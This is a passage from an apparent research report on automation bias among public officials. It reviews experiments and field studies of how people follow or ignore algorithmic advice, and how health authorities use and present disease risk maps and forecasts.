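Officials might also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. To test this, they gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname for about half of the participants and a typical Dutch surname for the rest. They limited this analysis to participants of Dutch descent.

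In the March 2020 group, 12.3% (about 47 of 383 people) followed the low score when it belonged to the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and 8.6% (about 35 of 409) when it belonged to the Dutch one. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 2.40, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The researchers call the result significant on a one-sided test, which is legitimate because they had predicted the direction in advance, but the evidence is still weak.

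The algorithm did not increase the apparent discrimination either. When the advice came from consultants, 12.9% of people followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% followed it against the Dutch teacher. When it came from the algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Most of the apparent discrimination came from people who thought they were following human experts, although the difference between the two sources could easily be chance.

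The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who followed the low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 5.0% of cases and against the Dutch teacher in 8.3%.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both of the civil servants' unusual results to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to flag applicants for childcare benefit as high risk. Staff who checked the flagged applications by hand wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments that ran to tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in mid-January 2021, and the civil servants received the survey about two weeks later. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of them named this case.

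Civil servants who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms were less wary of them, as we would expect if the scandal had caused the wariness. Among the 498 who said they hadn't known, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The totals imply figures of roughly 3.5% and 8.5% for the rest. Familiarity with public algorithms made no difference among the citizens who had answered a year earlier, which also supports this explanation.

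But in such a small group, the difference between 6.9% and 8.8% is about five people, and it still goes against the algorithm. Civil servants who know about public algorithms may also differ in other ways, such as having worked with a bad algorithm.

The scandal could also explain the reversal over surnames, since it was about discrimination as much as software, and the civil servants were gentler on the Moroccan-Dutch teacher even when the score came from consultants. They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with links to the government. The researchers mention this possibility and prefer the scandal as an explanation, but they can't separate the two without a survey of the same panel from before the scandal, and none exists. Their explanation is plausible. For health officials, it suggests at most that a public failure may make them warier of a tool for a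 while, though nobody measured how long the wariness lasted.

Some evidence of selective adherence comes from real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite research by Stevenson (2018) on Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made judges consider a risk score before deciding whether to release defendants until trial. Releases rose at first and then fell back almost to their earlier level. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one, though a comparison of court records can't rule out every other difference between the cases as an explanation.

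The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* also lists selective adherence among the risks of AI for civil servants and calls for research on it. A public health equivalent would be a manager who immediately accepts a "high risk" flag on a migrant neighbourhood but asks for a second opinion when the map flags a wealthy suburb. The Dutch and Kentucky results are a reason to check for this, but they can't show how common it is, because they concern decisions about people, and a "stereotype" about a district may come partly from memory of past outbreaks there.

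### How often people follow wrong advice

How often officials act on bad advice, whether from machines or people, may matter more to an authority than which source they prefer. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, where participants could check the picture against a guide, wrong advice from the AI changed the answer in 3.9% of all the cadets' AI trials and 9.0% of the public's, including trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate over-reliance rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

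The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower rate, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve, so the public had more reason to take advice. The cadets' rate was still lower after adjusting for practice scores, but the public had answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI tools.

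Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably isn't an under-reliance rate, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer in those trials didn't reject the advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

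Wrong advice did much more damage in an experiment with chatbot suggestions. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people claim food benefits. These caseworkers are not civil servants and don't rule on claims, but their job is to apply complicated public rules. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, and the other 94 saw one beside every question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, which let them set the share of correct ones at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

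Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of questions correctly, and those who received suggestions averaged 70%. To see how wrong suggestions affected accuracy, the researchers looked at the 35 questions on which some caseworkers had received one. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
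| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a chatbot must be right before it helps. If people respond to each suggestion as these caseworkers did, the break-even share of right suggestions is the loss in accuracy from a wrong suggestion divided by the gap in accuracy between a right one and a wrong one. On easy questions that is (75 − 30) / (85 − 30), or a little over 80%. On hard questions it is (22 − 13) / (68 − 13), or about one in six. A mediocre tool can therefore help officials who know little about a question and harm those who already know the answer. The 80% is imprecise because it rests on only four easy questions, but the break-even share is clearly higher for easy questions than for hard ones.

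Caseworkers also failed to use good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of hard questions correctly, an under-reliance rate of 35%. Caseworkers were poor at judging how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions however accurate it was.

This looks like automation bias, but the experiment can't quite establish it. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers could check suggestions only against their own knowledge, and nobody received the same suggestions from a human colleague for comparison. Following the chatbot was usually sensible on the hard questions. Following it on the easy questions is more worrying, because most caseworkers could have answered those alone. The nearest case in public health is probably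 a manager who asks a chatbot about a disease she rarely deals with. A manager who has run cholera campaigns for ten years is better able to object to a wrong suggestion, but these results suggest that she won't always do so.

### Effort and the kind of mistake

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, discusses automation bias and cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 paid online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors.

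Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra typing made workers more likely to accept the AI's figures, whether right or wrong. Those who had to type missed more errors, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers who didn't have to type, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model with more controls.

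An authority also makes overriding the map more work than following it if it asks officials for written reasons only when they override. Whether that does harm depends on how often the map is wrong and how often the overrides it discourages would have been right.

The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of misprints, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, so their over-reliance rates were 18% and 69% within the same short task. Some of the 69% is not deference, because many online workers would have got the rules wrong by themselves, and there was no group without suggestions to show how many. Still, a clerk who checks disease reports is in much the same position. She will probably notice a case count of 4,000 in a village of 300, but she is less likely to notice that a model has treated missing reports as zeros, because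 the resulting numbers look normal.

Among the 1,230 people whose attitudes to AI the researchers had measured at least a week earlier, those with a favourable view missed more errors than sceptics did. How people treated the later figures did not depend on whether the first three were all right or all wrong, or on a small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. Beck and colleagues warn that these results may differ for experts.

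### Why the results disagree

These experiments produced anything from almost no preference for machines to large losses from wrong advice, partly because they measured different things.

| Experiment | Advice known to be wrong | Contrary evidence in view | Same advice from a human | Group without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in some trials | Yes, in easier rounds | Yes | First answers serve instead |
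| Gosciak and colleagues | Yes, in some questions | Own knowledge only | No | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | Yes, in some tables | Yes | No | No |

The two experiments that included a human adviser found little or no extra deference to machines. The other two, on caseworkers and online workers, had no human adviser, so their results can't show whether participants would have deferred just as much to a human. All four experiments could therefore be right.

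Officials seem much less likely to defer to an algorithm when they have contrary evidence. Board members could read a one-line statement that a teacher was doing well, and few of them dismissed her. The caseworkers had no such evidence, and they did much worse when the algorithm's suggestion was wrong. A health official will probably act more like the board members if a district officer has written to her with contrary evidence, and otherwise more like the caseworkers.

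The evidence on how experience affects deference is mixed. Clinical research in *Stuck on Suggestions* indicates that less experienced doctors change their diagnoses more often when a computer disagrees, and that people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves. Among Gosciak's caseworkers, however, years of experience barely predicted accuracy. Experience with the tool itself may increase deference. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, the officials most at risk are those whose map has been right for several seasons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that deference could grow as officials get used to reliable tools, but none of these four experiments lasted longer than a single sitting.

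Findings on time pressure are also mixed. Some researchers have found that people rely more on automation when they are in a hurry, and others have found that they rely less.

These experiments differ most from the work of a health authority in their stakes. Nobody's job depended on the decisions about invented teachers, and we can infer little from a £0.75 bonus about how an official who fears a public inquiry would act. Real stakes might make her read the district letters more carefully, or follow the map to protect herself from blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but participants in the four experiments didn't have to answer to anyone for their choices, so the results can't show which effect is stronger for officials.

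The four studies also tested only how people respond to advice they receive, so they can't show how often officials would make omission errors in districts the tool didn't flag. Of the experiments here, only the 1999 flight task tested for these errors.

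## How do health authorities use risk maps and forecasts?

In the best field study, health workers paid more attention to places flagged on a risk map and probably less to others. But researchers in Africa, Asia and the United States have interviewed officials who had a map or a forecast and made little use of it. Nobody seems to have tested how health officials respond to an incorrect map, so there is no direct evidence of how common automation bias is among them.

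### Rhode Island's overdose map

In Rhode Island, a small US state, researchers ran a randomised trial called PROVIDENT from November 2021 to August 2024. They had worked with the state health department on a machine-learning model that predicts which neighbourhoods will have the most fatal overdoses over the next six months. The model flags the top 20% of neighbourhoods, and more than 40% of later overdose deaths have consistently occurred there. If the share is exactly 40%, a flagged neighbourhood has on average about 2.7 times as many deaths as an unflagged one ((40 / 20) / (60 / 80) ≈ 2.7), but 60% of deaths still occur in unflagged neighbourhoods.

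The researchers required at least one flag in each of the state's 39 municipalities, so the highest-risk neighbourhood in a low-risk town could be flagged while a higher-risk one in a city was not.

The researchers randomly chose the municipalities where an online map would show the flags. The model also made predictions for the other municipalities, but the map hid them. The researchers could then compare neighbourhoods in the model's top 20% that had visible flags with those that had hidden ones. After leaving out airports and similar areas, they had 809 neighbourhoods, with 499 in municipalities with visible predictions and 310 in municipalities with hidden ones.

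The map's 36 users worked for three community organisations that provide most of the state's harm reduction services, such as clean syringes and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention* (Skinner, Neill and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether any user clicked on each neighbourhood during each of five prediction periods. A click showed the neighbourhood's past flags, facts about its residents and its busiest places. Users also had to click before they could fill in a planning form.

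The table shows the share of neighbourhoods that got at least one click. The ratio compares visible flags with hidden ones, after adjusting for earlier flags and clicks, recent non-fatal overdoses, race and ethnicity, poverty, unemployment and rent.

| Period | Flag shown | Flag hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) | No flag, predictions shown | No flag, predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
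| 1 (from Nov 2021) | 92% | 52% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) | 40% | 33% |
| 2 (from June 2022) | 29% | 10% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) | 4% | 7% |
| 3 (from Nov 2022) | 61% | 43% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) | 22% | 36% |
| 4 (from July 2023) | 54% | 23% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) | 10% | 23% |
| 5 (from Dec 2023) | 32% | 33% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) | 32% | 40% |

In the first and fourth periods, users were clearly more likely to click on a flagged neighbourhood when they could see its flag. The result for the second period was in the same direction, but its interval starts at 1.00. The evidence was weaker still in the third period, and by the fifth there was no difference. The fifth period's result therefore doesn't support Skinner and colleagues' statement that they found an association in all the periods.

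They suggest that training at the launch may have raised early interest, and that by the fifth period some users were still clicking on neighbourhoods that had lost their flags. The second suggestion can't explain much, because in the municipalities with visible predictions, only 21 of the 161 neighbourhoods that users clicked on in the fifth period had lost a flag, and 111 had never had one.

The last two columns show that, from the second period onwards, users clicked on a smaller share of unflagged neighbourhoods where they could see the predictions than where they couldn't. These shares are unadjusted, and the difference was reversed in the first period. In the last three periods, users also clicked on a smaller share of all neighbourhoods, flagged or not, where predictions were visible. In the third period, for example, they clicked on 29%, compared with 38% where predictions were hidden.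 The flags therefore seem to have redirected users' attention without increasing it.

A map like this is meant to shift attention toward places with higher risk. An outreach worker with one free afternoon should probably spend it where the risk is 2.7 times as high. But most of the deaths occur in the places that lost attention, so using the map could lead to omission errors if staff stop looking for signs of trouble there. The study did not check whether staff missed any such signs.

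### How much a click can tell us

The comparison's design is flawed because the map cross-hatched the hidden areas to show that they weren't eligible for predictions. If users skipped these areas because of the hatching, the ratios in the table overstate the effect of visible flags. However, hatched neighbourhoods without a flag got more clicks than unhatched ones without a flag in four of the five periods, so the hatching can't simply have put people off.

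Skinner and colleagues partly address this problem by dividing the shown-to-hidden ratio for flagged neighbourhoods by the same ratio for unflagged ones, which cancels out any effect that hatching had equally on both. The adjusted ratios for the five periods are 1.37, 3.81, 2.20, 4.81 and 1.13, and the intervals for the middle three lie entirely above 1. Visible flags therefore widened the gap in attention between flagged and unflagged neighbourhoods, at least between mid-2022 and the end of 2023.

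The intervals may be too narrow, because the researchers randomised 39 municipalities but analysed 809 neighbourhoods, and neighbourhoods in the same town tend to resemble each other. They also warn that the model may flag urban neighbourhoods more often and that users may click on them more anyway.

The users also differ from the officials this report is about. All of them helped decide where resources went, and some were managers, but they worked for charities and none had to sign an order or defend it to a legislature.

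Over the whole study, users clicked on 630 neighbourhoods but submitted assessment or planning forms for only 84. The study didn't track where outreach teams went or how much naloxone they handed out, so it can't show whether flagging a neighbourhood changed the services delivered there.

Some of the clicks were also part of the arrangement with the organisations, so they show little about how far users trusted the model. *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* (Gray, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers asked each organisation to log in at least once every six months to view the neighbourhoods at higher predicted risk, and to complete at least one assessment form. They paid the organisations $200 an hour, up to $10,000 a year, for attending training.

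Most importantly, following a sound map isn't automation bias, and Skinner and colleagues didn't single out cases in which a flag was wrong and staff had reason to doubt it. Rhode Island may have had such cases, because the health department sends alerts when non-fatal overdoses jump in an area, and an alert can cover a neighbourhood that the model hasn't flagged. The researchers adjusted for non-fatal overdoses but didn't examine these disagreements separately. It would be useful to know whether staff followed the alert or the model, although they might sensibly use alerts to direct an urgent response that week and the six-month forecast to decide where to start a new outreach route.

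The staff's own judgement already agreed with the model to some extent. In the first period, they clicked on 52% of the neighbourhoods with hidden flags, compared with 33% of the other neighbourhoods in the same municipalities. *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* (Skinner, Goedel and colleagues, 2025) analysed the flags over time and found that 7.9% of neighbourhoods were always high risk and 73.4% rarely or never were. The remaining 18.7%, or about 150 neighbourhoods, were high risk in several periods but not all. The model could have told staff something new about this last group, because an experienced outreach worker probably knows which places are always dangerous but may well need a model to notice one that has recently become so.

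But staff had little time to act on what they noticed. Gray and colleagues held focus groups with 15 staff from the three organisations about six months after the launch. All three groups said they were short of staff and covering several roles at once, and the researchers concluded that burnout and repeated exposure to trauma could limit use of the map. Funders' demands for data also took up time. A fourth organisation had already left the project because it needed its staff for other services in high demand. Staff this busy may ignore a forecast even if they trust it.

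### Did the map prevent overdoses?

The trial's main outcome was the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents. The team posted results on 9 April 2026, according to an updated entry on Syfrah (2021), a website that copies clinical trial registrations. The entry defines the outcome but doesn't include the figures, which readers can look for in the official registry under NCT05096429. No journal article on the outcome seems to have appeared yet. The trial's lead investigator was due to discuss the findings in a webinar two weeks after the posting, but the announcement, NDARC's *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), doesn't include them.

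Providence Business News' *Overdose deaths in R.I. fall for third year in a row* reports that overdose deaths in Rhode Island have dropped by 50% since 2022. This statewide figure can't show whether the map helped, because it combines the municipalities where staff could see the predictions with those where they couldn't. Measuring the map's effect requires comparing the two groups.

Even that comparison will need care, because the same three organisations covered the whole state and the trial gave no extra resources to municipalities without predictions. If the organisations moved ten outreach visits a week from those municipalities to flagged neighbourhoods elsewhere, overdoses might fall in one group and rise in the other, and the difference would overstate the statewide benefit. If staff instead learned something from the map and applied it everywhere, the difference would understate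 the benefit.

If the results show no effect, the predictions may have been no better than what staff already knew, staff may have looked at the map and carried on as before, or they may have moved their visits but the visits didn't prevent overdoses. An authority would need to know which, because a better model would help only in the first case, but it couldn't tell from the click data alone.

### Malaria maps that went unused

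Some authorities have had risk maps and chosen not to use them. For *How useful are malaria risk maps at the country level?* (2020), Ghilardi, Okello and colleagues read the national malaria plans of Kenya, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and interviewed 64 people in 2017 and 2018: 14 in Kenya, 17 in Malawi, 27 in the DRC and 6 who worked internationally. The interviewees included staff of the national malaria programmes, donors and researchers.

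Kenya, Malawi and the DRC all had modelled maps of the share of people infected with the malaria parasite. Researchers make these maps by testing people in some places and using a statistical model to estimate the rate everywhere else. Only Kenya used its modelled map in its national plan. Malawi chose a map of the cases that clinics had reported in each district, and the DRC chose one from a 2013–14 household survey. The survey map was much less detailed, showing only the country's 26 provinces, while the modelled map went down to districts.

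One reason for the difference is that Kenya had more use for a map. Malaria there is common around Lake Victoria and on the coast but rare around Nairobi, so the government can save a great deal by sending nets and spraying teams only to some counties. Malaria is common in most of the DRC, and the national policy was to give nets to the whole population, so a map could not have changed that policy much. A map could have guided indoor spraying, but mining companies did the spraying in the areas where they operated.

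People in Malawi and the DRC also distrusted the data. They said they couldn't tell which surveys had gone into the model, and they doubted that a few survey sites could represent a whole district. That doubt was reasonable, because the model's estimates are less certain when there are fewer sites. But they were more forgiving of their own clinic reports. One Congolese official admitted that these weren't very reliable but found them good enough to show which areas were worse off than others.

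Kenyan officials had worked for over 20 years with the research group that supported them, and had influenced which data went into the map. Officials in the other two countries felt left out. An aid worker in Malawi told the researchers that a national programme that wasn't involved in a study at the start may be unwilling to accept its results.

The most troubling reason is that officials preferred maps that matched their expectations. The DRC's malaria programme found that the survey map fitted its clinic data better than the modelled one did. In Malawi, the modelled map showed no fall in infections between 2000 and 2010. Another analysis had suggested that malaria programmes there had reduced child deaths, and an alliance of African leaders had given the country an award for its progress. Ghilardi and colleagues point out that the two analyses measured different things and can't be compared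 directly. Even so, the recent award gave Malawi's programme an obvious motive to doubt a map that showed no improvement.

The interviews can't establish that this was algorithm aversion, because nobody checked whether the modelled maps of Malawi and the DRC were more accurate than the ones the officials chose. If the modelled maps were less accurate, the officials chose correctly. The interviews are also about eight years old, and both the maps and the clinic data may have improved since.

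The study was part of an internal evaluation of the projects that had supplied the modelled maps, so the evaluators had reason to hope that countries were using them. This makes their finding that two of the three countries were not using the maps more credible.

Kenya's officials also used the map to explain their decisions to county governments, which often want nets and spraying whatever their level of risk, because these are visible to voters. One interviewee said the map helped the national programme show that a refusal was "not because we don't like your county". This is a good use of a map if low infection rates really were the reason. But a ministry that had left a county out for political reasons could use the same map to give the same explanation, and the county would have no way to tell the difference. Officials also used maps to steer donors towards particular areas, estimate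 how many drugs and tests to order, and show progress as the colours grew lighter from year to year.

### Maps that agree with local knowledge

The 11 Pennsylvania officials who tried out an overdose risk map had a related complaint. One told Sivaraman and colleagues that the risk score only highlighted areas the department already knew about. In the DRC, officials rejected a map partly because it disagreed with what they knew. These reactions leave a map very little room to be useful, because officials find it redundant when it confirms local knowledge and suspect the model when it contradicts that knowledge. A forecast can improve a decision only where it differs from what officials would have guessed, so they need a reason to believe it there, such as a record of how often it was right when it disagreed with officials in the past.

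The Pennsylvania officials did question what they saw. One noticed that in some areas a higher opioid dose unexpectedly seemed to lower the risk score. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that doctors may already be watching patients on high doses closely. Another official pointed out that people who see no doctor may be at greater risk but don't appear in a prescription database. Objections like these protect against commission and omission errors. But the researchers had invited all forms of criticism, and the officials didn't have to make any decisions that day.

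The officials doubted that they could act on a score alone. Some wanted a threshold with a stated action attached, which is close to a pre-agreed trigger, mainly to help them persuade other people. One said that a score above a threshold is easier to explain to partner organisations. This is understandable, because a small health department has to win over hospitals, police and county leaders. But officials could then act on a threshold because it is easy to explain, before anyone has worked out how often it would be wrong.

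An official also suggested comparing each area's score with its own earlier scores, and gave a drop from 12.2 to 11.8 out of 20 as an example of progress. The drop might be a real improvement, but a change that small could also be chance, and without a margin of error, users of the score cannot tell which.

The areas on the map were a more basic problem. The prototype used zones built from US postcodes, some of which crossed county lines, and the officials said they didn't allocate resources by those zones. They suggested census tracts or neighbourhoods instead. An official who gets a forecast for an area she doesn't manage has to work out what it means for her own area before she can use it, and she may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

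### Forecasts that nobody has authority to act on

In the Horn of Africa, many people who work on disease control use weather and climate data, but far fewer use model outputs. For *Development of a climate-sensitive disease forecasting tool in the Horn of Africa*, Cornell, Kankya and colleagues (2026) interviewed 63 people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Uganda, 29 of whom worked for governments. The figures below are calculated from their percentages for Kenya, Somalia and Uganda.

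| Country | People interviewed | Used climate or environmental data | Used modelled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Uganda | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Somalia | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 51 | 41 | 17 |

Four-fifths of these 51 people used climate or environmental data to support decisions about disease, but only a third used modelled output. In focus groups, participants said that cost, a shortage of technical expertise and poor internet access made digital systems hard to maintain.

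Kenya is ahead here, as it was for malaria, which fits the idea that long cooperation with researchers makes officials more willing to use models. But Cornell and colleagues recruited interviewees through existing networks and personal referrals, so the Kenyan figure may partly reflect whom they knew. Many interviewees worked in animal health or weather, or for charities and universities. Reported use of modelled output could also include reading a forecast once and then ignoring it.

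Vietnam shows why an official might ignore a forecast even if she believes it. Pham and colleagues reviewed Vietnamese policy and found that the government had moved quickly to encourage forecasting. Eight of the 15 documents in force date from 2024 to 2026. A 2025 law on disease prevention provides for forecasting and early warning. A 2026 health ministry circular adds temperature, rainfall and humidity to disease surveillance and covers warning thresholds for individual communes (small local government areas).

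The same documents give officials little guidance on how to validate a model or adopt it officially, and they only weakly link forecasts to actions that officials have authority to take. The ministry's plan for 2026 recognises climate risks but does not define forecasting thresholds. These gaps help to explain why one official said that software of unknown accuracy has no legal basis. Vietnamese law allows an agency to make a forecast, but an official who spends money because of one may still struggle to show that she had the authority to do so.

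Suppose a forecast gives a province in Vietnam a 60% chance of a dengue outbreak next month. If the official responsible sprays now and no outbreak comes, she has spent public money without clear authority, and auditors may ask why. If she waits and the outbreak arrives, she can release emergency funds and follow a recognised procedure. Waiting is safer for her even when it is worse for the province. The manager who follows the map to protect herself does the opposite, because under her rules following it is easier to defend. More training in how to read forecasts would do little for the Vietnamese official. A trigger agreed in advance and formally adopted by the ministry would help her much more, because she could cite it to justify acting early.

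These studies show that officials in many places don't open the forecast, don't believe it or can't act on it. An authority that worries only about officials blindly obeying its software may therefore be focusing on the wrong problem. None of the studies measured how accurate the unused forecasts were, so they can't show how many outbreaks officials could have prevented by using them.

### The experiment nobody has run

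Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they gave health officials a deliberately inaccurate risk map. The PROVIDENT researchers used a reasonably accurate map, and researchers in the other studies asked people what they thought or did. Health authorities therefore have to guess how often their officials would follow an incorrect flag from experiments in other fields, on teachers' contracts, aircraft and food benefits.

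For the missing study, researchers would take a past season with known outbreak locations and change the district names. They would then recruit people who choose districts as part of their job, such as programme managers and provincial health officers, and ask each of them to place 20 teams among 100 districts. The study should use a past season because errors planted in its map can't hurt anyone. In a live map, a district that wrongly lost its flag might have an outbreak and no team to respond.

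The map would be right about most districts, but researchers would plant two kinds of error in it. The software would wrongly flag some districts because it counted cases twice, and would fail to flag others because it treated missing reports as zeros. Evidence against each error would be somewhere in the file. The missing flags would let researchers count omission errors as well as over-reliance.

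For comparison, a second group would get the same list from an epidemiologist and a third would get no list. Half of each group would learn at the start that they had to explain their choices to a panel afterwards. This would help show whether officials who expect to explain a decision read the files more carefully or use the map to avoid blame. The study could also run for several seasons in a row, with an accurate map in the first few, to test whether a good record makes people stop checking.

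The main obstacle is probably finding enough officials. Suppose 40% of them follow a mistaken flag when it comes from the model and 30% follow the same flag when it comes from the epidemiologist. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 people in each group if each made one decision. For a difference between 40% and 20%, they would need about 80 in each group. Having each official judge several planted errors would reduce these numbers, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. PROVIDENT had 36 users and the Pennsylvania study had 11 officials, so the experiment would have to recruit in many countries, perhaps through the training courses that programme managers already attend.

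A simulation would still leave out much of the job, including pressure from politicians and the knowledge that a mistake could kill someone. Researchers could partly make up for this by studying records of how real maps were used. The neighbourhoods just inside PROVIDENT's top 20% must have had nearly the same predicted risk as those just outside it, apart from the few included only because every municipality had to have a flagged neighbourhood. If outreach visits dropped sharply at the cutoff, staff were responding to the flag, because the risk hardly changed there. The same comparison would work for cholera or malaria lists if the authority had kept the underlying risk scores and a record of where its teams went.

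## How should a risk map and its role be presented?

A risk map should show which of its estimates are uncertain, and the accompanying text should name the person who makes the decision. Showing uncertainty is difficult. In experiments, people have made different decisions from the same numbers when only the colours changed, and they have trusted a map less when it showed how uncertain its data were.

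### How a map makes an estimate look like a finding

Suppose the map of 100 districts has two colours, with the 20 highest estimates in dark and the rest in pale. Four of the districts might look like this:

| Rank | Estimated chance of an outbreak | Plausible range | Colour on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 88% | 75–95% | Dark |
| 20th | 34% | 18–50% | Dark |
| 21st | 33% | 17–49% | Pale |
| 100th | 1% | 0–4% | Pale |

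The 20th and 21st districts have different colours although their estimates are only one percentage point apart, while the 1st and 20th have the same colour although theirs are 54 points apart. If the estimates for the 20th and 21st each have a standard error of 8 points, and the errors are independent, the chance that the 20th really has the higher risk is about 54%, barely better than a coin toss. A reader who sees only the colours will think the authority has found a difference. Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Risks*, cite earlier research in which people treated things inside a visual boundary as different in kind from things outside it, even when they weren't.

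Using five colours instead of two makes each jump smaller but creates more of them. Continuous shading has no jumps, but readers struggle to match a shade to a number. A better remedy is probably to keep the cutoff at the point where the teams run out and put stripes on every district whose plausible range crosses it, so that the minister can see which choices are close.

The size of an area also misleads. If a mountain district of 20,000 people covers a quarter of the map, a city of a million covers a tiny part of it, and both are shaded dark, nearly all the dark area represents about 2% of their combined population. On maps of total cases, places with more people nearly always look worse. Juergens (2020), in *Trustworthy COVID-19 Mapping*, criticises a map from Twitter that coloured US states by their total confirmed cases, mostly in red, and recommends mapping cases per 100,000 people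 instead.

Disease rates are unreliable in small populations. *Geovisual analytics to enhance spatial scan statistic interpretation*, a paper on mapping cervical cancer deaths, lists this among the main issues in disease maps, along with class boundaries and colour. Suppose the true rate of a disease is 50 cases per 100,000 people everywhere. A district of 2,000 people would have one case on average. By chance, about 37% of such districts will have none, and 26% will have two or more, which makes their rate look at least double the true one. A district of 200,000 would average 100 cases and will usually have between 80 and 120. The darkest and palest districts on the map will therefore mostly be those with the fewest people, although everyone faces the same risk.

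Modellers deal with this by smoothing, which means moving each district's estimate towards those of its neighbours, and moving it most where there are the least data. In one simple version, a district's own data get a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of people tested and k is a constant the modeller chooses. Suppose surveyors tested 10 people in a district and found no malaria, while the neighbouring districts average 30%. If k is 40, the district's own data get a weight of 20%, and the map shows 24%. If the surveyors had tested 400 people and still found no malaria, the map would show about 3%.

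Both estimates are sensible, and smoothing usually makes a map more accurate overall. But the 24% comes entirely from the neighbours, and the map shades that district the same as one where surveyors tested thousands of people and found 24% infected. The officials in Malawi and the DRC were asking about this difference when they couldn't tell which surveys lay behind their malaria maps. A mapmaker can show it by marking survey sites with dots, or by hatching districts whose estimates come mostly from data collected elsewhere.

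### Colours, borders and categories

Matzen and colleagues asked online workers in the United States to imagine living in a cabin near a wildfire. In each of 135 rounds, participants read the chance that the cabin would burn, either in a sentence or on a map with an X for the cabin, and chose to stay or leave. They earned small bonuses for good choices and did best if they left whenever the chance was 40% or more.

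In three experiments, with 96, 72 and 80 people, fewer participants left when the map showed lower risk in a more transparent colour. The difference was largest on maps with nine narrow bands of risk. In the first experiment, participants in the 40–50% and 50–60% bands left significantly less often with these maps than with any other kind, even though leaving was the right choice. Changing the colour from blue to orange made little difference. Black borders around the bands helped a little, but not significantly.

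*Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) tested whether people simply take darker colours to mean more danger. In the first of three experiments, 96 people saw maps on which either the high-risk or the low-risk bands were darker. Without borders, they left in 57% of rounds when the low-risk bands were light and 63% when they were dark. With borders, the rates were 60% and 61%. In the other two experiments, with 60 people each, light and dark bands alternated. People were again more likely to leave a dark band, sometimes even when the legend gave it a lower probability than a light one.

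These effects are modest, but they are a problem for a health map, where a pale district with a 45% chance of an outbreak can look safe beside a nearly black one at 90%. In Matzen's first experiment, people who read the risk in a sentence left in 66% of rounds. Someone who always chose correctly would have left in 67% if the rounds were spread evenly over nine levels of risk, as they were in the 2024 study. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but the close match is a reason to print the number on each district rather than rely on its shade.

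Borders between bands are harder to judge. They seem to help people tell the bands apart, but a thick line between the districts ranked 20th and 21st also suggests a real divide between them. Printing "34%" and "33%" on either side of the line would reduce that false impression.

Time pressure may matter too. In an earlier set of wildfire experiments with 180 people, the choice of map made little difference when participants had time to think. When they had to hurry, those whose maps used a spectrum of distinct colours did best, and those given text or a simple boundary were among the worst. A map for planning a seasonal campaign may therefore need a different design from one used for urgent decisions in a control room.

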